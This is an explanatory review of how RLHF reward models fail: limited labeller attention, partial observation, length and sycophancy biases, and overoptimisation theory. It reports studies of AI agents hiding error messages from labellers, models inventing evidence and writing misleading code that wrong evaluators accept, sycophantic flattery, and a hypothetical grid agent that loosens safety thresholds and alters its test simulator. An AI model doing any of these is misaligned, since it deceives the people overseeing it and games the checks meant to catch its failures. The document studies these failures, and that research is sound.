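Labellers can split almost evenly because two responses are nearly equal or because they mostly miss a large difference. If two poems have a true gap of 0.1 and labellers read them with full attention, the better poem wins 52.5% of the time. If a security hole makes one program 5 points worse than another, but labellers' attention to the hole is only 0.02, they perceive a gap of 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, and the safer program also wins 52.5% of the time. Bradley–Terry training therefore gives both pairs a gap of 0.1, which is right for the poems but far too small for the programs.

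Choices alone can't show which kind of pair it is. Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, which gives log-odds of 0.41. Each row of this table fits that result exactly.

| True gap, A minus B | Attention | Default towards A |
|---|---|---|
| +0.41 | 1 | 0 |
| +4.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | +1.41 |
| anything | 0 | +0.41 |

Xing proves that this is always possible. For any true scores and any levels of attention, setting $b$ to the observed log-odds minus $\alpha\Delta$ reproduces the votes, so neither a larger model nor more votes of the same kind would let us decide between the explanations. To infer even the order of the scores, we have to assume that labellers have no default tendencies. The true order then has to agree with every clear majority, but the gaps can still be any size, and an even vote is uninformative because attention may have been zero.

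Response times may help, as they did with differences between labellers. In the experiment with the bars, a choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. Average times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds when they differed most. Xing's conclusion that timing could separate near-ties from large differences that labellers failed to resolve seems too hopeful. To a labeller who never notices the security hole, the two programs look equally good, so the choice will probably take as long as if they were. In the drift-diffusion model, if attention scales the speed of the drift, both the choice and its timing depend only on $\alpha\Delta$. Timing would then reflect only the difference that the labeller perceived.

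Errors on pairs that seem close may do more harm than errors on clear ones. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) flipped 30% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and retrained a small reward model. When the flips fell on the pairs with the smallest score gaps, the model reversed its preference on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when they fell on the pairs with the largest gaps. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding by Wang, Zheng and colleagues that reversing the labels with the lowest gaps improved a model. The two studies may define a low gap differently, since Wang, Zheng and colleagues counted a gap as negative when the models contradicted the label.

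### How many labels does low attention cost?

Suppose there is no default tendency, the level of attention is known, and the only question is whether A is better than B by $\delta$ or worse by $\delta$. Xing shows that any method whose chance of error is at most $\epsilon$ in either case needs at least

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{2(1-2\epsilon)^2}{\alpha\delta\,\tanh(\alpha\delta/2)}$$

labels. When $\alpha\delta$ is small, this is about $4(1-2\epsilon)^2/(\alpha\delta)^2$. For a gap of 1 and a 5% chance of error, the bound is about 3.5 labels at full attention and 324 when attention falls tenfold. The square arises because a tenth of the attention tilts the vote about a tenth as far from 50%, and detecting a tilt a tenth the size takes a hundred times as many votes.

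These are lower limits. A simple majority vote needs more, with 11 labels at full attention and about 1,080 at a tenth of full attention. At zero attention, no number of labels is enough.

The same arithmetic affects which pairs a developer should send back for more labels. If a vote is split because nobody noticed the difference, each new label is nearly a coin toss, even though under Bradley–Terry labels are most informative about the gap when the vote is close to even. Xing's results imply that a few labels from people who look carefully can be more informative than hundreds from people who don't.

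### When part of what happened is out of sight

Sometimes labellers cannot see the difference between two responses, for instance because an AI system searched the web or ran commands in the background and showed them only a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a labeller who sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses by expected value under that belief. With unlimited data, ordinary training then produces a reward model that scores each outcome by how good it looks to the labeller.

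In their main example, an AI agent installs graphics software, and labellers read a log of its work. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the installation, a labeller may think either that the agent didn't attempt it (worth 0) or that it failed and hid the error. Suppose the labeller thinks there is a 10% chance that such a log hides a failure, and the outcomes have the following values.

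| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation worked | Success message | 10 | 10 |
| Installation failed, error visible | Error message | −5 | −5 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | Nothing | −8 | −0.8 |

If half of all attempts fail, an agent that leaves errors visible has a true and apparent value of 2.5. An agent that hides them has a true value of 1 but an apparent value of 4.6, so training favours hiding. Training stops favouring hiding only if the labeller thinks a silent log hides a failure more than 62.5% of the time.

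Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy looks better than the best policy because labellers overestimate it more. Too much suspicion causes a different problem, which they call overjustification. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a suspicious labeller assumes the agent skipped the job. The agent learns to print a long, detailed log, which the labeller dislikes but prefers to uncertainty. The log reduces the policy's real value but makes labellers underestimate it less.

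They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever training picks a policy that isn't truly best, provided that the truly best policy doesn't also have the highest apparent value and that each course of events always produces the same observation. For any policy, apparent value minus true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The learned policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best one, so this difference is larger for the learned policy. Its average overestimate must therefore be larger, its average underestimate smaller, or both.

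Even if a developer knows exactly what labellers believe about the things they can't see, the labellers' choices may not determine the true values. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. Suppose labellers think the two cases are equally likely and act as if success is worth 10. Success could be worth 10 in both cases, or it could be worth 0 when the agent leaves errors visible and 20 when it is set to hide them. Labellers would make the same choices either way, but a policy trained on the second set of values would hide errors. In four small simulations, allowing for the labeller's beliefs produced the best policy three times, though the theory predicts that one of those successes was luck. Ordinary training never produced the best policy.

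Another theorem shows that when the choices do determine the true values, small mistakes about labellers' beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But those beliefs are hard to describe at all, because nobody forms a complete picture of everything an agent might have done.

### Length

Length is easy to see, but checking whether a long answer is correct takes effort, so labellers with limited attention should favour long answers. The chatbot users' votes in *WorldPM* fit this, as does a 2023 experiment with StackExchange upvotes. Singhal and colleagues trained a policy against a reward model learned from those upvotes, and its answers became longer while their quality fell, according to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024).

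Reducing everything people care about to a single number loses a lot, and the traits that remain tend to be easy to measure, such as wordiness, deference and formatting. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls these traits "survivor features".

Labellers may not be the only source of the bias towards longer responses. Wu flipped half of the HH-RLHF labels at random, which leaves no information in them, and trained a reward model on the result. Its scores had a correlation of 0.39 with length, compared with 0.16 for the original labels. (The paper writes one figure as $\rho$ and the other as $r$, so they may be different measures.) Cleaner labels therefore might not remove the bias entirely.

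### Flattery and agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this preference carries over into the reward model's score.

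When a user states a false belief, some responses may agree with it and others correct it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits labellers' choices between these responses, the agreeing ones get a higher average score exactly when the log-odds of labellers preferring agreement, averaged over every pairing of an agreeing response with a correcting one, are positive. Labellers can therefore favour agreement in most pairs without giving it a higher average score. For example, if agreement gets 60% of the vote in nine pairings but only 1% in a tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.09, which slightly favours correction.

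Shapira and colleagues then measured the effect in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or an unjustified challenge to the AI's answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that accepted the user's error and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Because the model was instructed to agree or disagree, its responses may not be typical. The experiment also didn't examine the labels used to train the reward models.

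Labellers who favour agreement with the user may find it kinder, or they may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, the problem should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture, but a well-known failure at OpenAI is consistent with it.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Its early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One of these changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses.

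OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update, because its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in the trial liked it. The trial was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' approval, so a shared taste for flattery would raise both. Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single response rather than comparing two, and the update combined several changes, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of human labels. It is still good evidence that approval from many people can be misleading.

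### Tracing a habit to its reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, beginning with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After that model's launch, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions.

To find the cause, researchers compared outputs for the same task with and without the creatures, and checked how each reward scored them. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The model also mentioned the creatures in responses without that personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's outputs as training examples. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and had the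 same habit.

OpenAI doesn't say whether human labels produced this reward, so the case is not direct evidence of a bias among labellers. It does show how a harmless-looking bias in a score can become a visible habit, and how to look for such a bias. People can easily spot a goblin, but a bias towards plausible but false statements would be much harder to notice.

### Models that persuade their evaluators

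If labellers reward responses that look right, training may teach a model to produce responses that only look right. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after training on human feedback, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. All four kinds of misleading language that the researchers tracked also became more common. For instance, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8% on political prompts.

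Wen and colleagues tested whether such training makes people worse at judging a model's answers. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs. For each task, people judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions, without knowing which was which. The 35 evaluators for the reading task had three minutes per question. The ten programming students who judged the programs had ten minutes per question and could run their own tests.

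| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and kept its arguments consistent. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote. Rewarding true correctness instead improved accuracy and led the models to mislead people far less often.

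However, the reading experiments have serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage. The policy saw only the beginning, which didn't contain enough to settle the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to be right, and the reward model could reward only arguments that sounded convincing. When they reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and the full passage, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of staying flat. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators.

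The critique undermines the claim that ordinary training produces this effect, at least on the reading task. The remaining result fits the theory of partial observation fairly well, because a model trained on a reward computed without the evidence learned to persuade, and people with too little time to read the passage believed it. The programming result is also flawed, because about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and the reward was a pair of automatic tests that imitated hurried evaluators. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but the size of the effect in a well-built training system is still unknown.

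### What would have to change in the labels?

The easiest remedy is to keep the labels and correct the score, for example by subtracting the effect of length. But the labellers' choices aren't enough to determine how much of that effect is bias. If every extra 100 words adds 0.5 to the log-odds of being chosen, perhaps 0.2 reflects useful detail and 0.3 is bias, or the other way round. Subtracting the full 0.5 would penalise useful detail. A developer could measure the bias by adding pairs whose true difference in quality is known, such as a response and the same response padded with repetition. Any preference for the padded version would be bias. This helps only if labellers have the same bias on ordinary pairs, and only with biases someone has already thought of.

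For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that keeps training from making agreement with false beliefs more common. It subtracts a penalty from each response that agrees with the user's error:

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{corrects}]}\right\}$$

The averages are over the starting policy's responses, and $\beta$ is again the strength of the KL penalty. If every agreeing response scores 2 and every correction scores 1, the penalty for agreeing is 1, which cancels its advantage. The policy then agrees as often as it did before training, so any sycophancy it started with remains. The method also requires a way to identify when the user is wrong, and a detector that can tell agreement from neutrality even when training rewards the policy for fooling it.

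Giving labellers more time per comparison helps only if it raises their attention. Under the label bound, if spending ten times as long on each pair raised attention tenfold, developers would need about a hundredth as many labels, and total labelling time would fall tenfold. Total labelling time would still fall if attention rose by more than a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. But nobody seems to have measured how attention to AI responses grows with time. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and still made more errors, but the difference in time is too small to indicate much about the effect of an extra hour. Extra time also can't help labellers see an error message that isn't in the log.

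Asking labellers to justify their choices is a weak check, because a fluent explanation is poor evidence of careful reading. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and then explain each choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the response they had rejected. The page didn't show the two responses side by side, which made the swap easier to miss. The swap didn't affect the original labels, so the experiment doesn't show that those labels were wrong.

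Experts would help if they notice differences that other labellers miss and don't share the same bias. OpenAI's testers, for example, sensed something wrong with the GPT-4o update. AI assistance, such as a second model that writes tests or points out errors, could make hidden differences easier to find, but its own biases would then enter the labels. When Wu put explicit social pressure on AI judges to change their choice, the median model did so in 91.4% of trials. An assistant like that could confirm whatever the labeller already believed.

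When labellers cannot see the differences between outputs, they need to see more of what happened. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgements of partial records with a few expensive judgements of complete ones, or finding a way to question the AI system about what it did. Questioning the system requires honest answers, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

Some shared leanings may not need correcting. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes labellers whose judgements extend the designers' own, those who provide evidence, and those who have authority to decide. A preference for long answers is simply a decision when labellers have authority over style, but it is a source of error when they are providing evidence about accuracy. Coyne recommends separating the questions and collecting labels for each in a way that suits it. A developer could then ask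 ordinary users about tone, and give specialists the time and records they need to check the facts.

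## Why can a model that predicts choices well be a bad target for optimisation?

Even if labellers had no biases and saw everything that mattered, a reward model trained on their choices could be a bad target. Researchers measure a reward model's accuracy on typical responses, but optimisation favours the responses with the highest scores, some of which are rare responses that the model scores far too high. Suppose a model overrates one response in a thousand and underrates another. Both errors lower its test accuracy by about the same small amount. A policy trained to get high scores will avoid the underrated response, which does little harm, but it will produce the overrated one as often as it can.

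### An example with three responses

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which a policy can produce three responses to a prompt.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance under the starting policy | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| True quality | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Score | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

The score is 60% true quality and 40% a feature unrelated to quality. C has much more of this feature than the others (1.0, against 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B), so its score is $0.6\times0.4+0.4\times1.0=0.64$, slightly above A's.

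This model looks good on the starting policy's own responses. If we draw pairs at random from that policy and keep those with two different responses, 92% are A against B, which the model orders correctly. It gets the other pairs, A against C and B against C, wrong, so its accuracy is 92%. The correlation between score and quality is 0.88.

Best-of-N sampling first helps and then does harm.

| Responses drawn | Average score | Average quality |
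|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 19 | 0.626 | 0.741 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |
| No limit | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The starting quality of 0.743 and the final quality of 0.400 are Gans's figures. The accuracy, the correlation and the other best-of-N figures are new calculations from the same numbers.

With four draws, selection mostly replaces B with A. With 100 draws, the sample contains C 87% of the time, and the model picks C whenever it is there. From 19 draws onwards, the selected response is worse on average than one chosen at random, although its average score is still rising.

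Training with a KL penalty shows the same pattern. Average quality peaks at about 0.86 when the penalty strength $\beta$ is about 0.035. It falls below its starting value when $\beta$ is less than about 0.008 and approaches 0.40 as $\beta$ approaches zero.

The harm depends on how the errors are distributed across responses, not on their size. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that scores do no damage if they are too high by the same amount for every response. In Gans's example, the scores of A and B are too low by 0.28 and 0.12, and only C's is too high, by 0.24. Wahi also describes a real case in which someone optimised a prompt against an AI judge. The pass rate for the model's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The model's precision at identifying defects, which was the actual task,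 did not change.

### Low error does not ensure low regret

A policy's regret is how far its true quality falls below that of the best possible policy. In Gans's example, full optimisation leaves a regret of 0.5, because the policy produces C (true quality 0.4) instead of A (0.9).

Making the model more accurate doesn't necessarily reduce this. If C has a probability of $e$ under the starting policy and A and B share the rest equally, the share of pairs that the model orders wrongly is

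$$\frac{4e}{1+3e}$$

This is 7.5% when $e$ is 2%, and 0.4% when $e$ is 0.1%. It can be as small as we like, but full optimisation still ends at C with a regret of 0.5. When $e$ is 0.01%, a test with 1,000 pairs has about a two-in-three chance of containing no pair with C, and the model then scores 100%.

A rarer error takes more optimisation to reach. Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as common, so if C has a chance of one in a thousand, best-of-4 picks it at most 0.4% of the time. If C has probability $e$ under the starting policy, a policy that produces only C has a KL divergence of $\log(1/e)$ from it. This is 3.9 when $e$ is 2%, 6.9 when it is one in a thousand and 13.8 when it is one in a million. Each extra unit of KL budget therefore lets the policy concentrate on an error that is 2.7 times rarer. Wahi cites an upper limit of $\log N-(N-1)/N$ on the KL divergence for best-of-N,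 which is 0.6 for four draws and 3.6 for 100.

Wahi notes that how far a policy moves doesn't by itself show how much harm to expect. The policy can move a long way towards responses that the reward model scores correctly, or a short way towards an error that was already fairly common.

In the example, C's score is wrong but constant. In a real reward model, the labels also constrain scores least for rare responses. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, explain that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards kinds of response that the training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality can dominate the score. More labels of the same kind may not correct these scores, as Zhu and colleagues' four-response case showed.

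### Can a KL penalty contain the errors?

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X is the error. In this model, whether a KL penalty is enough to keep errors from doing harm depends on how often the starting policy produces extreme errors and on whether errors are related to quality.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance of an error larger than $x$ in the score is $1/x^3$. Errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by about 15 at a KL divergence of only 0.15. Producing errors above a million once in 100,000 responses raises the average score by the same amount, at a KL divergence of 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues prove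 that for any heavy-tailed score and any KL budget, however small, some policy within the budget has an average score as high as we like. If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy can be almost no better than the starting one.

When errors have light tails, the same trick requires a large KL divergence. For example, if the chance of an error larger than $x$ is $e^{-x}$, any policy that raises the average error by 10 has a KL divergence of at least 7.6.

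If errors are also independent of quality, optimisation is safe. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by

$$e^{U/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$$

When $V$ and $X$ are independent and these averages are finite, the second factor does not affect the distribution of quality. The policy reaches the same quality as if it had been trained on $V$ directly, though it moves further from its starting point. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, if quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

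A less accurate model can therefore be a better target. If quality and error are independent and both follow the same normal distribution, the score orders only 75% of pairs correctly. But on average, half of any increase in the score is an increase in quality, however far selection goes. The model in Gans's example is right 92% of the time, but it ruins the policy because its largest error is on the worst response. Heavy tails are not the cause, since its scores are all between 0 and 1.

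Weaker conditions than independence can fail. Kwa and colleagues consider errors that average zero at every level of quality, but vary widely for ordinary responses and vanish for very good and very bad ones. In their example, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and errors have a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1. The highest scores then go to ordinary responses with lucky errors. As the threshold for selection rises, average quality levels off at 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but among ordinary responses those near 1 need the least luck.)

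Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case real reward models resemble. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, with no sign of heavy tails. Its results on random strings of tokens were less clear. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring string they found 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

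Strictly speaking, a model that reads texts of limited length can't have heavy-tailed scores, because there are only finitely many texts. In practice, though, some reachable texts may still have enormous scores, and a stronger search might find them. The evidence for light tails is therefore reasonable but limited to two small models. The assumption that errors are independent of quality is much less plausible. Earlier experiments, described in the next section, found that optimising against small reward models eventually lowers quality. Kwa and colleagues argue that if the tails are light, the likely explanation for this decline is that errors and quality are related.

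### Scores that can never mislead

A stronger guarantee would be that raising the score never lowers true quality. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a score hackable with respect to the true standard if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They prove that if policies can vary freely, even within a small region, a score is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true standard does or gives every policy the same value.

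A policy's expected score is the average of its responses' scores, weighted by their probabilities, so a model can rank every response correctly and still rank policies wrongly. Suppose we correct the order in Gans's example, so that A scores 0.9, B 0.7 and C 0.4, and the only remaining error is that B's score is 0.1 too high. A policy that always produces B scores 0.7, while one that produces A and C equally often scores 0.65. Their true qualities are 0.6 and 0.65, so the worse policy gets the higher score. Such reversals are impossible only if the gaps between scores are all proportional to the gaps in true quality.

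Considering only policies that are nearly optimal, or that nearly always make the same choice, doesn't help, because their choice probabilities can still vary a little. But useful unhackable scores do exist if there are only finitely many policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans or doesn't clean each of three rooms. If cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen are each worth 1, it is safe to reward only the attic and the bedroom. Rewarding only the attic is unsafe, because that reward ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning both is worth more. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem for finite sets by adding the condition that the policies must not all lie on one line. If every policy is a mixture of A and C, for instance, any score ranks the policies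 correctly, ranks them in reverse or ties them all.

A language model's probabilities can vary almost continuously, so the theorem's main premise nearly holds in practice. But the theorem proves only that a misleading pair of policies exists, not that training ever moves from the better one to the worse one. With the corrected scores above, full optimisation ends at A, the best response, even though the score is hackable. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", but they conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem doesn't support that conclusion without further assumptions about how training proceeds.

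*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what developers worry about. Given a score that correlates with true reward on a base policy's behaviour, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that score earns less true reward than the base policy. Under this definition, the corrected scores do not lead to reward hacking, but Gans's original scores do. Although the original scores have a correlation of 0.88, fully optimising for them lowers quality from 0.743 to 0.40.

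### How much information would a safe score need?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, approach the problem through information. They imagine an agent that knows its environment perfectly and chooses whatever policy maximises a fixed score $\hat r$. They then ask how many bits of information the score must contain about the true reward $r^*$ for the result to be safe. The lower bound is

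$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\Big)$$

Here $V^\dagger$ is the lowest average reward that counts as safe. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises a score unrelated to anyone's wishes. Marklund and colleagues expect this to go very badly. $\mathrm{Bern}(v)$ is a coin toss that comes up heads with probability $v$. The chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome can be averaged over the environments it might face, and $p$ is the highest such average for any outcome.

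The factor $1/p$ arises because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the designer in effect has to supply a list of them. On average, the agent has to go through about $1/p$ of the outcomes on the list before it finds one it can reach.

Suppose $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001 and $p$ is one in a million. The KL term is then about 4 bits, and the score needs at least 4 million bits. A choice between two responses supplies at most one bit, or at most 0.28 bits if labellers pick the better response 80% of the time. At that accuracy, the designer would need at least 14 million labels, or at least 14 billion if $p$ were one in a billion.

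The theorem's main premise, that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, is far from practice. Under it, knowing that one outcome is good gives no information about any other, whereas a reward model relies on similar responses deserving similar scores. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups whose members share the same reward, and $p$ is the chance of reaching a group. Their argument that this chance may be no higher than for a single outcome assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all reachable or all unreachable. But a broad group such as "the user gets a correct answer" is surely easier to reach than any one exact sequence of events.

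The bound hardly matters for a chatbot answering a single prompt, because the policy can produce any text. If the outcome is just that text, $p$ is 1 and the score needs only 4 bits. A reward model built on a pretrained language model also starts with information about what people value, learned from human writing, and this counts towards the total. The theorem is more relevant to agents doing long tasks in complex environments. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that maintains software for a power grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. It reduces outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and passes the tests by changing the simulator.

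The theorem also assumes complete optimisation. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a tiny amount of information is enough for some score to improve on an uninformed policy, provided that score is optimised weakly enough. Weaker optimisation is also why best-of-4 does better than best-of-100 in Gans's example.

### An accurate model can be a slow teacher

Accuracy alone also doesn't make a reward model good for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, however accurate the reward model is, training raises the reward slowly when reward variance is low, meaning that the model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy currently produces.

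A simple case shows why. Suppose a policy chooses among a few responses with probabilities $p_i$, and training adjusts the underlying logits by gradient ascent. If $\bar r$ is the average score, it rises at the rate

$$\sum_i p_i^2\,(r_i-\bar r)^2\;\le\;\sum_i p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

The right-hand side is the reward variance, so training can't be fast when the variance is small.

If the scores in Gans's example were instead 0.62 for A, 0.61 for B and 0.60 for C, the new model would order every pair correctly. But at the start of training without a penalty, true quality would rise only about a fourteenth as fast as under the faulty scores, because those separate A from B much more clearly. With enough training, the accurate model would give the better result, since it leads to A and the faulty one leads to C. A developer could also remove the initial disadvantage by multiplying the accurate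 scores by 14. The disadvantage is harder to remove when a model separates some responses well but gives almost the same score to those that the policy usually produces.

Because the variance depends on the policy's responses, a reward model that works well for one language model can work badly for another. The paper proves this and confirms it in experiments. A leaderboard that ranks reward models by accuracy alone can't show this, because it gives every developer the same ranking.

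### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

A reward model's accuracy on benchmarks can be a poor guide to the quality of the policy it produces. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the leading reward models of the time, those with higher scores on RewardBench tended to produce worse policies when used for training. This doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because the comparison covers only top models. When models are all fairly accurate, other differences between them can easily matter more.

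*RMB* tested whether a different kind of benchmark better predicts how well reward models select responses. It had reward models choose the best of five responses, then ranked the models by how well their choices did on outside tests of knowledge, helpfulness and safety. RewardBench's ranking matched this one poorly. *RMB*'s own rankings correlated positively with it, and generally more so when the benchmark required a model to score one good response above several worse ones instead of judging a single pair. These lists are also harder than pairs. GPT-4o, for example, was right on 81.5% of helpfulness pairs but only 63.9% of helpfulness lists. A model fails a list if it scores any of the worse responses above the good one, just as one overrated response is enough to spoil best-of-N.

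*RMB* didn't test reinforcement learning, which its researchers considered slow and unstable. *RewardBench 2* (2025) did, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. Six of its reward models were built on versions of the policy's own base model and trained on prompts similar to those used in PPO. Their benchmark scores ranged from 59.9 to 68.7, but the policies trained against them all scored between 59.5 and 60.4 on the downstream tests. The policy trained against the highest-scoring reward model did only 0.2 points better than the policy trained against the lowest-scoring one. Differences of a point or two between reward models, like those NVIDIA reported when comparing ratings with preferences, may therefore be a poor guide to the policies they would produce.

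Other reward models in the same study were built on a different base model or trained on unfamiliar prompts. They did well on the benchmark and in best-of-N sampling, but the policies trained against them with PPO lagged behind. One likely reason is that best-of-N only chooses among responses the starting policy already produces, while PPO keeps changing the policy and can lead it to produce responses that such a reward model scores inaccurately. Low reward variance on the policy's responses could also explain the result, and the benchmark scores aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

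## How far can a policy be optimised against the model before quality falls?

Overoptimisation is the stage at which raising the score lowers true quality, as eventually happens in Gans's example. To find where it begins for a real reward model, researchers must measure true quality at many levels of optimisation, which takes more human judgements than most can afford.

### A large model in place of people

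*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this cost by replacing human labellers with a gold reward model, whose scores count as true quality by definition. The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher, and the researchers trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each of these smaller models and tracked the gold score.

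The gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these two curves fit the gain in gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

In the first curve, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ determines how soon errors in the reward model cancel that improvement. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 1/4, the gain peaks at 1 when $d=2$, which is a KL divergence of 4 and takes about 150 draws. It returns to zero at $d=4$, after about 24 million draws. Halving $\beta$ would double the peak gain and move the peak to about 24 million draws, so a developer with a reward model that robust would run out of computing power before overoptimisation began. The curve for reinforcement learning falls more slowly after its peak, returning to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence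 of the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-N.

The researchers chose the formula for the best-of-N curve using data with N up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000. $\beta$ fell as reward models grew larger, regularly enough to predict the peak. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

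Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, so the same KL divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in the two methods. The methods differed much less in how the gold score changed with the small model's score.

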